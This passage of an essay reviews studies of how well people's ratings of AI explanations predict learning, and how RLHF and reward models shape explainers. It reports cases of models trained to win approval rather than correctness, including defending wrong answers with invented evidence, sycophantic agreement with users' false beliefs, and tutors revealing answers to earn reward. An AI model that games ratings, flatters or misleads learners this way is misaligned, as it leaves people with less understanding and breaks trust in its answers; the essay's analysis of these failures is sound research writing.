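Balepur and colleagues also tested whether AI models could pick the more helpful plans. They asked GPT-4o to choose, and separately had it follow each plan to see which worked better. They also tried six *reward models*, which learn from people's choices to predict which output people will prefer. Developers can use these predictions to train AI models. The table shows how often, in percent, each method picked the more helpful plan and how often it picked the one users preferred.

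| Method | Helpful, maths | Helpful, trivia | Preferred, maths | Preferred, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' choices | 52.0 | 55.7 | | |
| GPT-4o's choices | 58.7 | 56.3 | 67.3 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o's results with each plan | 57.3 | 62.7 | 55.3 | 49.0 |
| Six reward models (range) | 51.3–60.0 | 50.7–53.3 | 53.3–66.7 | 59.7–66.3 |

Every method picked the more helpful plan less than 63 percent of the time. Balepur and colleagues conclude that reward models are better at predicting what people prefer than what helps them. This was true of all six reward models in trivia but only two in maths.

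These low figures are partly due to the measure of helpfulness. With so few users per plan, chance will sometimes make the worse plan look better, and even a perfect judge would then seem to make mistakes. The two plans for a question may also have often been about equally good, which would leave little to judge. The researchers report that the better plan in each pair led to clearly better results, but they used those same results to decide which plan was better, which would produce a gap even between equally good plans.

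Still, GPT-4o's own results matched the measure for 94 of the 150 trivia questions, which would rarely happen by chance if the measure were only noise. So some plans probably were more helpful than others, and people were bad at choosing the more helpful ones.

### Choosing the less helpful plan

To find out what people were responding to, the researchers measured five simple features of each plan: number of steps, words per step, variety of vocabulary, readability and number of words shared with the question. Together, these accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in users' preferences in maths and 14 percent in trivia. They accounted for none of the variation in helpfulness in maths and 5 percent in trivia.

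Users preferred shorter plans, and in trivia they were partly right, because shorter plans did help. They also liked trivia plans that repeated words from the question, and maths plans with repetitive wording, such as "find *x*, find *y*", perhaps because these looked well organised. Most of the variation in users' preferences was unrelated to these features, so the results don't show that people simply choose by appearance. The features explained much more of the variation in the AI judges' preferences, 37 percent in maths and 58 percent in trivia.

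The researchers also read all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. One was about a basketball player who scores 345 points in 15 games. In each game, she makes four free throws, worth one point each, and five two-point shots. The question is how many three-point shots she makes per game.

The first plan works with totals for the season:

1. Free throws bring in 4 × 15 = 60 points, and two-point shots bring in 5 × 2 × 15 = 150.
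2. That leaves 345 − 60 − 150 = 135 points from three-point shots.
3. She therefore makes 135 / 3 = 45 three-point shots, or 45 / 15 = 3 per game.

The second plan starts with a single game:

1. She scores 345 / 15 = 23 points per game.
2. Free throws and two-point shots account for 4 + 10 = 14 of them, which leaves 9.
3. She therefore makes 9 / 3 = 3 three-point shots per game.

Both plans are correct, and most users preferred the first. But only 30 percent of the people who used the first plan got the right answer, while everyone who used the second did. Balepur and colleagues think people chose the first plan because they had learned to add things up before dividing. The second may be easier because it has smaller numbers and fewer multiplications. People using the first plan can also easily forget to divide the 135 points by three, a step missing from the researchers' own printed calculation.

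In other cases, people would have had trouble foreseeing the problem, because they couldn't know what the search engine would do without trying it. One trivia question asked for the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan told users to look for his "major films" and the other for his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, but five of them typed that phrase into the search engine and ended up on the page for *John Carter*, which wasn't the answer. Only two thirds of those who used this plan answered correctly, compared with everyone who used the "major films" plan.

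People also overlooked outright errors. In one maths problem, every user preferred a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result.

Correct plans could be unhelpful too. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts by users and GPT-4o using some of the least helpful plans, and found that most failures came from carrying out a correct step incorrectly. One plan included a step to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price of a bracelet, and a user counted six letters instead of seven.

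This experiment tested how well people could use a plan, not what they learned from it. Someone might follow the second basketball plan to the right answer but still be unable to solve a similar problem without it. Plans don't have to explain anything, either. People also chose a plan before using either one, and they might have chosen better after working through the problem.

### Feedback on maths mistakes

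In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested explanations more directly and collected ratings after people had practised. They recruited American adults online and asked them to write an equation for a rectangular enclosure beside a river, with 200 feet of fence on three sides and none along the river. A correct answer is *x* + 2*y* = 200, where *x* is the length of the side opposite the river and *y* is the length of each of the other two fenced sides. They excluded people who got this right, which left 400 who needed to learn it.

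They then tried three similar problems. The first was about a dog yard with 500 feet of fence and a 10-foot gate, for which the equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback, which the researchers assigned at random:

- The first group saw only the correct equation.
- The second also saw a general explanation and a diagram.
- The third saw the same explanation and diagram, and a language model explained any mistake they had made.
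- The fourth chatted with a language model that used *Socratic tutoring*, which means asking questions that guide a person to the answer instead of stating it.

One participant in the fourth group left out a whole side of the dog yard because that side had a gate. The tutor first asked for the perimeter without a gate, and later asked whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant then corrected the equation.

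Participants then used six-point scales to rate how helpful the feedback had been and how well the instruction had prepared them. They took a test straight away. Three of the five test questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as one with two gates instead of one. Another was like the river problem, and the last was a challenge that combined several features. The table shows the average ratings, the test scores in percent and the time spent practising.

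| Feedback | Helpful | Prepared me well | Practice-like questions | Challenge question | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 4.18 | 3.80 | 41 | 46 | 6.8 |
| General explanation | 4.43 | 3.85 | 48 | 41 | 6.8 |
| Explanation of own mistake added | 4.77 | 4.14 | 42 | 36 | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutoring | 5.03 | 4.67 | 54 | 42 | 13.3 |

Asher and colleagues found that the three groups that received some kind of explanation, taken together, rated their feedback 0.45 SD more helpful than the first group did. Their scores on the practice-like questions were only 0.19 SD higher, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.094), and they did no better than the first group on the other questions.

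This comparison makes explanations look better than they were because it includes the Socratic tutoring. We estimate from the averages in the table that the two written explanations alone raised helpfulness ratings by about a third of an SD and scores on practice-like questions by about a tenth. But the margin of error for the scores is roughly nine percentage points either way, so the written explanations may have taught people nothing extra, or enough to justify their higher ratings. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that people overrated them.

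Explaining people's own mistakes raised the average helpfulness rating from 4.43 to 4.77, while scores on the practice-like questions fell from 48 to 42 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the ratings difference came close (p = 0.052). The researchers suggest that the extra text may have been redundant or too much to process.

Socratic tutoring, by contrast, seems to have improved both ratings and learning. Compared with the two groups that read explanations, participants who had a tutor rated the feedback 0.34 SD more helpful, felt 0.52 SD better prepared and scored 0.24 SD higher on the practice-like questions (p = 0.048). They also found the session less frustrating. The researchers had expected tutoring to produce no extra learning and a greater sense of effort. Unlike the Harvard physics students, people who had a tutor apparently didn't take the extra work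 as a sign that they were learning less.

One likely reason is that tutored participants could see themselves succeed. They corrected 64 percent of their mistakes during the chats, and those who corrected more felt better prepared and scored higher. Solving a problem after getting it wrong is better evidence of learning than finding an explanation easy to read. But the researchers also instructed the tutor to be warm and congratulate people enthusiastically, which may have raised ratings regardless of what people learned.

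The gain in learning is less certain than the gain in ratings, because it barely reached statistical significance and appeared only on questions like the ones people had practised. Tutoring also took nearly twice as long, so people in the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra time on more problems.

The four kinds of feedback can be compared in six pairs. In five of them, the feedback that people rated as more helpful also led to higher average scores on the practice-like questions. On the challenge question, this was true of only two pairs. Most of these differences in scores are small enough to be chance, but the contrast suggests that how well ratings seem to predict scores can depend on the test.

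Before the test, the participants predicted an average score of 47 out of 100, which was surprisingly close to the 48 percent or so of available points they earned on average. They had just tried three problems and found out whether they were right, which probably gave them a realistic idea of how they would do.

An individual's rating was still only a weak sign of how much that person had learned. Across all 400 participants, scores on the practice-like questions correlated at 0.26 with ratings of helpfulness and at 0.31 with how well prepared people felt. Some of this relationship is probably due to differences between participants rather than the feedback, because those who solved more practice problems on the first attempt tended to give higher ratings and do better on the test.

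None of these experiments tested what people remembered later. Asher and colleagues gave their test within minutes, and the other two measured success during the session. The results from the US Air Force Academy suggest that an immediate test may make ratings look like a better measure of understanding than they are.

### Text added to charts

Other researchers collect only ratings. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, studied charts meant to show how an AI model reached its predictions. One was a picture of a circuit board with coloured areas showing what had led the model to suspect a fault. Others showed which facts about a patient had affected a prediction of medical risk. Such charts can be hard to read, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a short text to go with each one.

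The 128 participants saw seven charts with the text and the same seven without it, in random order. For each chart, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction. The text raised the average rating of understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and the average rating of trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The results were similar for the 75 people who passed all the attention checks.

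Trust rose most among people whose sense of understanding rose most. Statistically, the increase in felt understanding accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust. This doesn't show that one caused the other, since the same people gave both ratings and may have raised both because they liked the text.

Truss and colleagues did not test actual understanding. They did not ask participants to predict what the model would do with a different circuit board or to find a mistake in one of the texts, and they did not check whether participants trusted the model's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones. The researchers acknowledge that the text may have given people a better understanding or only an illusion of it, and recommend testing comprehension, error detection and reliance on the model.

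The circuit board shows how felt understanding could differ from actual understanding. People learned from the text that yellow areas had strongly influenced the model's assessment and that an inspector should check a connector on the left side of the board. This helps with reading the picture, but it doesn't explain how the model tells a faulty connector from a sound one. Yet the text increased people's agreement that they understood how the model worked by 0.53 points, the largest increase for any of the seven charts. As with zippers, people may have answered a slightly different question from the one the researchers asked.

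The text for the circuit board also included a finding that such pictures had raised human inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. Someone could sensibly trust the model more after reading this without understanding any better how it works.

It would help to have a comparison group that saw text of the same length with no useful information about the chart. If that group's ratings of understanding also rose, part of the original increase would come from having more to read, as may happen when an explanation includes irrelevant neuroscience.

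### Length and wording

In experiments, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations can make people more confident without good reason. Participants who read a language model's standard explanations also overestimated how often its answers were right.

Users in Balepur and colleagues' study, however, preferred shorter plans, perhaps because they saw each extra step as more work. Someone judging an answer may instead take extra text as a sign that the model has good reasons for it. If so, lowering the ratings of all longer responses would correct the error in how people rate answers but worsen the error in how they rate plans.

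Changing the explanations worked better. When Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the wording to reflect how confident the model actually was, participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Participants improved without becoming experts on the questions, because they relied on how sure the model sounded, which was now a better guide to whether it was right.

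## What does training on ratings do to an explainer?

Developers train models on people's choices between AI answers, although those choices are a weak guide to which answer will help them. The effect on a model's explanations depends on how weak a guide the ratings are and on what the model can change to raise them.

### From choices to scores

Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe from around the time ChatGPT came out:

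1. The developer takes a model that can continue any text and teaches it to answer questions by having it imitate about 10,000 example answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers to roughly 100,000 questions, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices.
3. The language model answers another 100,000 or so questions. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

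To turn choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

This is the same curve as in item response theory, with the gap between two scores in place of the gap between a person's skill and a question's difficulty. Equal scores give a 50 percent probability, a gap of one point gives 73 percent and a gap of two gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible. If 73 out of 100 people prefer one explanation of the seasons to another, the best-fitting gap is one point.

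Only the gap between the two scores matters, since adding ten points to both changes none of the predictions. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an explanation is good, only that people would probably choose it over one with a lower score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". People's choices don't record their reasons, so if they choose an explanation because it is correct, and it is also longer, the reward model may learn to give longer explanations higher scores.

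### From scores to a trained model

In the third step, the algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the ideal result is a model that gives each answer with a probability proportional to

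original probability × e^(score / β)

Suppose the model was equally likely to give either explanation of the seasons before training, and their scores differ by one point. If β is 1, the trained model gives the preferred explanation 73 percent of the time, as often as people chose it. If β is 0.25, it does so 98 percent of the time. Training can thus make the model almost always give an explanation that raters preferred only moderately.

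Training on ratings also makes a model's answers less like the ones people write. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers, giving more weight to those other people preferred. These models predicted new human answers less well than models trained on the same answers with equal weights. This need not make a model a worse explainer, because people may write brief, incomplete explanations but prefer to receive patient, thorough ones.

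As of 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training, including practice on problems whose answers a program can check. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) still describes RLHF as the main way to shape behaviour that a program can't check.

### Picking the best-rated explanation

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having a language model write several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. Even weak ratings help with this.

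Suppose a model writes *n* explanations of the seasons. Suppose also that the ratings of its possible explanations and the actual understanding they produce both follow bell curves, and that the two are linearly related with a correlation of *r*. An explanation rated *z* SD above average then produces, on average, *r* × *z* SD more understanding than an average one. So the expected gain from picking the best-rated explanation is *r* times the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. The table shows the gain for *r* = 0.3.

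| Explanations to choose from | Expected highest rating (SD above average) | Expected gain in understanding (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 |

If ratings and understanding have a correlation of 0.3, the higher-rated of two explanations teaches more only about 60 percent of the time, but picking the highest-rated of 16 raises understanding by half a standard deviation. Ratings that predict understanding only as weakly as people's choices between step-by-step plans would still raise it by between 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations.

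Training can help for the same reason. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light training makes any feature of a model's answers more common if answers with that feature already tend to score higher. The paper studies a bad habit, but the result also applies to good features, such as leaving people with a better understanding.

### Trading understanding for polish

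Ratings can also make an explainer worse. Let *u* be the understanding an explanation produces and *s* its polish, such as smooth wording, tidy formatting and a confident tone. Raters respond to both, but mostly to polish:

rating = 0.3*u* + 0.9*s*

The explainer has limited space, so it can't maximise both *u* and *s*. Suppose its best explanations satisfy *u*² + *s*² = 1. It starts with *u* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.8, which gives a rating of 0.18 + 0.72 = 0.90.

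On this curve, the rating is highest when *u* and *s* are in the same proportion as their weights, one to three. Then *u*² + (3*u*)² = 1, so *u* is 0.32 and *s* is 0.95. Moving to this point raises the rating by about five percent, from 0.90 to 0.95, and cuts understanding by nearly half, from 0.60 to 0.32.

Even with the same raters, an explainer can increase understanding by picking the highest-rated explanation or reduce it by trading it for polish. If understanding and polish varied independently and by the same amount, these ratings would correlate with understanding at 0.32, about as strongly as in the first calculation. That calculation assumes the explainer draws explanations from a fixed population, in which higher-rated ones produce more understanding on average. The second assumes the explainer can change the mix of understanding and polish, and has reached a limit where more polish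 means less understanding.

A poor explainer is not yet at that limit. Suppose it starts with *u* and *s* both at 0.2 and always changes in whatever way raises its rating fastest. Understanding first rises to 0.43, when the rating is 0.94, and then falls to 0.32 as the rating rises to 0.95. A developer who looks only at the ratings would see improvement throughout. The penalty for moving away from the original model might stop the training before understanding falls, but only by luck, because it doesn't measure understanding.

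The exact curve is invented, and real explainers may not face such a trade-off. A clear layout, for example, can make an explanation both more polished and easier to use.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training raises people's approval more than it raises correctness. The study trained small, now long-outdated models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program.

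For the questions, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Programs earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how much approval rose and how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs before and after training.

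| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before (%) | Wrong outputs accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. After training, the models defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence for them, including statistics.

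Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the experiment. Its code cut off the passages so early that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question, and the reward models didn't see the passages at all. The language model therefore had little chance of becoming more correct, and the reward models couldn't reward it for doing so, which left *s* as almost the only thing that could improve.

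Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, compared with about 50 percent throughout training in the original setup. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations, so they haven't shown that the better-trained model would mislead people less. But the original results are poor evidence of how this training affects a model that has the information it needs to improve.

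Both teams measured whether answers were correct, and neither tested what people could do after reading the arguments.

### Length, formatting and jargon

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues studied which features raters and reward models favour. They examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers often use to train reward models. When only one of two answers used lists or similar formatting, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent.

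These choices aren't necessarily mistakes, because a list may be easier to use and an answer with technical terms may come from a better-informed writer. To isolate each feature's effect, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers so that mainly that feature changed. For example, it rewrote an answer about exercise and healthy blood pressure to be about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Other rewrites made answers longer or added lists, flattery or vague claims. People then compared 100 pairs of answers for each feature.

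On average, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with those of reward models trained on the dataset. So people slightly disliked these features when little else differed, while the reward models tended to score responses with them higher. People and the reward models disagreed on more than half the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15 percent of those that tested lists. Apparently, the reward models learned to score lists highly because people like them, but exaggerated a slight tendency in the data to favour jargon. A model trained to score well with these reward models could write explanations that its own raters would not have chosen.

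People don't always prefer longer answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that has simply learned to favour length will get these comparisons wrong.

### Agreement

Learners often suggest an explanation and ask whether it is right. If the pupil in Chicago tells a model that summer comes because the Earth is closer to the Sun, agreeing with her may please her even though it will teach her nothing.

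Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour this kind of agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and produced 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. When they then picked the best-scoring of several answers, having more answers to choose from made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

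Picking the best-rated explanation improves understanding only if higher-rated answers to the *same* question tend to produce better understanding. Ratings and understanding can be positively related across all questions and still be negatively related for questions that contain a misconception, where a correction matters most.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are the cause, the bias should be strongest when users rate the answers to their own questions. The researchers haven't tested this, but it is a worry for any explainer trained on ratings from the learners it teaches.

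### Correcting the scores

One way to correct a reward model is to retrain it on extra comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature always loses. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, disagreement between reward models and people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Most of the improvement was in jargon and vagueness. But disagreement over lists rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, and over flattery from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, because the retraining made the reward models penalize these features more than people do.

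Another approach is to find and remove a pattern in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports mixed results. After the removal, one reward model switched from a correct answer to a user's wrong one less often on a general knowledge test (36.2 percent of the time, down from 50.0) but more often on maths problems (88.7 percent, up from 75.6).

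Even a correction that works may cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model while deducting points for length. With the largest deduction, answers averaged 170 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 204 without a deduction. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Training without the deduction caused none of these changes.

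Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Penalising one part of an answer's polish can lead the model to increase another part that the reward model also rewards. A model that has to be brief is likely to drop its expressions of doubt, so its answers sound more confident. The model may have dropped them because it had less space, rather than because sounding confident raised its score. Either way, a developer who checked only the length of the answers would have thought the correction had worked.

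Developers usually test bias corrections on a fixed set of answers, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts or overcorrects the bias. They recommend measuring length, confidence and agreement in the answers the trained model writes, since these will differ from the fixed set. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed one bias without causing another.

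Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the scores of answers that agree with a false belief, by just enough to keep training from making such agreement more common. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tried it in training. The method also requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief.

### If satisfaction also counts

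On the evidential view, nothing makes up for the loss of understanding in the example. Someone who holds the constitutive view can reply that some of what raters reward is worth having. A widow may be glad of a doctor's gentle wording, and a pupil may enjoy a well-told explanation of the seasons. If each point of polish gives the listener a point of satisfaction, the move to the highest rating adds 0.15 points of satisfaction.

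But understanding still falls by 0.28 points, so the move is an improvement overall only if a point of satisfaction is worth nearly twice as much as a point of understanding. If only earned satisfaction counts, the extra polish adds nothing, because satisfaction already exceeded understanding at the start. The listener then ends up with less understanding and less earned satisfaction.

Someone who values satisfaction and understanding equally would want *u* and *s* to be equal, at about 0.71 each. Starting from 0.6, the explainer should then give up some polish to produce more understanding, but training on these ratings leads it to add polish and produce less understanding.

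## What could an AI explainer be trained on instead?

Developers could score explanations by measuring what people can do afterwards, predicting what they will be able to do, or having experts judge the teaching, instead of asking people which explanation they prefer. The table lists five options.

| Training signal | When it arrives | Main cost | How an explainer could raise it without improving understanding |
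|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' later test results | After days or months | Many learners and a well-designed test | Teach only what the test covers |
| Prediction that the learner will answer correctly | At once | Data on how learners respond | Ask easier questions |
| Simulated students' results | Within minutes | Checks against real students | Exploit differences between simulated and real students |
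| Expert rubric for teaching | At once, if a model applies it | Experts' time to write and check it | Show the listed features without helping |
| Ratings after the learner has used the explanation | After an exercise | The learner's time | Set easy exercises and praise people for solving them |

### Later test results

The most direct option is to reward an explainer when people do better on a later test. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest large experiment, a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Students practised on a website where an AI tutor could explain concepts and error messages but was instructed not to give direct answers. Half the students worked through a fixed series of problems, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem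 to suit the student. Everyone then took a written exam without digital devices.

The main analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students. Those with the adapted problems scored 0.15 SD higher on the exam. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The researchers had planned to exclude students who missed the exam or cheated, but they also excluded 154 final-year students, whose course was shorter and who had the adapted problems for only about half of it. With these students included, the effect falls to about 0.11 SD and is no longer statistically significant.

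The researchers did not train the algorithm on exam results. It earned its reward by choosing problems of the right difficulty, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard):

reward = 1 − 0.25 × |chosen difficulty − suitable difficulty|

The algorithm worked out the suitable difficulty by estimating how many serious attempts a student would need to solve a standard problem. Suppose she needs five at first and would need only one after mastering the topic. She should get easy problems while more than 60 percent of this gap remains, then move up a level when it falls to 60 percent, and again at 40 and 20 percent. In the researchers' model, a student who learns at a moderate speed has 70 percent of the gap left after one easy problem and 49 percent after two, so her third problem should be of medium difficulty. The algorithm would earn only 0.75 for giving her a hard one.

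This reward is available after every problem, whereas an exam at the end of the course can't show which of more than a hundred choices helped. But it depends on the researchers' assumptions about how people learn, including that harder problems teach more. The exam tested those assumptions. Because the algorithm never trained on exam scores, it had no chance to learn how to raise them without teaching Python.

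The experiment also suggests that training an explainer on exam results would take a lot of data. The researchers randomly gave the tutor one of three styles: asking students to explain their reasoning, leading them through structured practice, or acting as a "learning buddy". Exam scores did not differ significantly between the styles, but with about 250 students per style, differences of less than roughly 0.17 SD could easily have gone undetected. So even a five-month course at ten schools could rank the three styles only if their effects differed considerably, while the standard method of training on ratings uses about 100,000 comparisons.

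A test can also measure the wrong thing. At the US Air Force Academy, the professors who raised calculus scores most were generally not the ones who best prepared students for later courses.

### Predicting the next answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, avoided the wait by using a *student model*, which predicts whether a student will answer the tutor's next question correctly. They collected several possible replies at each point in a maths tutoring conversation and scored each one as follows:

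score = λ*y* + (1 − λ)*r*

Here *y* is the predicted probability of a correct answer, *r* is a mark for teaching quality between 0 and 1, and λ sets the balance between them, normally at 0.5. When two replies' scores differed by more than 0.1, the researchers used them as a training pair, choosing the preferred reply by score instead of by human preference.

In one conversation, the problem is about Chloe, who buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student, Alejandra, thought Chloe made $60 profit on each dozen, because she forgot what Chloe had paid. GPT-4o replied that the profit on half a dozen is $5 and asked Alejandra to recalculate the total. The trained tutor only asked her to halve $50 to find the cost of half a dozen. Both replies got full marks for teaching, but the predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.59 after GPT-4o's reply and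 0.84 after the trained tutor's. With λ at 0.5, the replies score 0.80 and 0.92.

The trained tutor's reply gives away less of the solution. But a student who can halve $50 may still not know to subtract the cost to find the profit, which is what Alejandra got wrong. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the tutor raised its predictions mainly by setting more manageable tasks. This may be good teaching, or it may only make the next answer easier. Testing the student on a new profit problem without the tutor would help show which.

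Across the test conversations, the predicted probability of a correct student answer averaged 0.65 with the trained tutor, 0.49 with GPT-4o and 0.45 with human tutors. This is weak evidence of better teaching, because the student model that made these predictions also supplied the training reward. The student model could distinguish correct from incorrect answers fairly well (0.76, where 0.5 is chance), but those answers came from GPT-3.5 playing the students.

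Scarlatos and colleagues also asked two university students to rank replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. On average the students ranked the trained tutor first, but their rankings hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.06. The researchers call the lack of real students the most significant limitation of their work.

### Solving the problem and giving away the answer

An AI tutor that is rewarded when students solve problems can earn the reward by telling them the answer. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI tutors, describes an experiment in which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor in conversations with simulated students. The tutor revealed more solutions when training put more weight on solving the current problem, but stricter requirements for good teaching reduced the number of problems solved.

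Suppose students solve 95 percent of problems when the tutor reveals the answer and 60 percent when it gives hints. A tutor that earns one point per solved problem scores highest by always revealing the answer. If it loses *p* points for each reveal, revealing earns 0.95 − *p* on average, so hints score higher only if *p* is more than 0.35.

These figures don't show whether 0.35 is the right penalty. Some students who fail with hints may learn from the attempt, while others may give up, and a worked solution might have taught them more. The developer would need to see how both groups do on another problem later.

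Scarlatos and colleagues tried several balances between teaching quality and the chance, predicted by a student model, that a student would answer correctly. As λ, the weight on the prediction, rose from 0 to 1, the predicted chance generally increased and marks for teaching fell. But the goals seemed to support each other at the extremes. Ignoring the prediction entirely lowered the marks for teaching, and ignoring teaching quality entirely did not raise the predicted chance of a correct answer.

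### Simulated students

Simulated students are cheap, and researchers can reset them to hear two explanations of the seasons from the same starting point, which is impossible with real students. But simulated students may be easier to teach than real ones. Adak and colleagues list five flaws that can make a tutor look better than it is. The examples in the table are invented.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
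| Fake confusion | The simulated pupil claims that summer comes when the Earth is nearer the Sun, then drops the idea after one vague hint. |
| Leaked answers | The underlying model already knows about the Earth's tilt, so the pupil answers correctly after a useless explanation. |
| Leaked profile | The pupil's description mentions a liking for diagrams, so it reports understanding any explanation with a diagram. |
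| Shared biases | The same model plays the pupil and judges the tutor, and favours the same style in both roles. |
| Unrealistic learning | The pupil asks for help more readily than real pupils, makes different mistakes or learns faster. |

According to Adak and colleagues, teachers have found simulated students unrealistically attentive and consistent, and comparisons with real students have shown that the simulated ones make different mistakes and learn differently. More detailed descriptions don't necessarily help, because a simulated student can fit its description and still react unrealistically to an explanation.

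Developers should check simulated students for the specific task they will be used for. A simulated student may be good enough to tell hard questions from easy ones but useless for testing Socratic tutoring. To train an explainer, developers need to know whether the explanations that help simulated students most also help real students most. They could test a sample of explanations on both groups. If different explanations worked better for each group, training on the simulated students could make the explainer worse for real ones.

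### Rubrics for good teaching

A rubric lists the features of good teaching, so experts can use it without waiting to see what anyone learns. Scarlatos and colleagues used a rubric to have GPT-4o check whether a tutor's reply was accurate, moved the student forward, identified the mistake, gave a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student. GPT-4o also gave each reply an overall mark out of ten.

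Rubrics can catch errors that a student might not notice. A reward based only on the student's next answer could miss a false statement that was irrelevant to the question. The researchers' small model was accurate in 82 percent of its replies before the training and 97 percent after.

The other five points depend on a theory of good teaching, which may be wrong. For example, Asher and colleagues found that explaining people's own mistakes did not detectably improve their learning, so a tutor could earn full marks for identifying mistakes without helping students learn more. Human tutors averaged only 7.0 on the rubric, compared with 9.4 for GPT-4o, partly because they often just told the student to try again. They may have taught worse, or the rubric may give higher scores to the fuller, more encouraging replies that language models tend to write.

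People also apply rubrics inconsistently. The two university students' overall marks correlated at just 0.15. GPT-4o is more convenient than a panel of teachers, but it marked its own replies slightly higher than the trained tutor's, while the students preferred the trained tutor. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may favour its own work.

### Ratings after use

Developers could also keep the ratings but collect them after people have tried to use the explanation. A pupil would read about the seasons, answer a question about Sydney and only then rate how helpful the explanation was. Balepur and colleagues similarly argue that developers need feedback from people's real interactions with AI, not just their preferences between answers that look helpful.

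Ratings that people give after using an explanation should be better calibrated, as they seem to have been for the trainee teachers who watched the video about energy. It is less certain that these ratings would discriminate better, because in the maths feedback experiment, even ratings people gave after practice were only weakly related to test scores.

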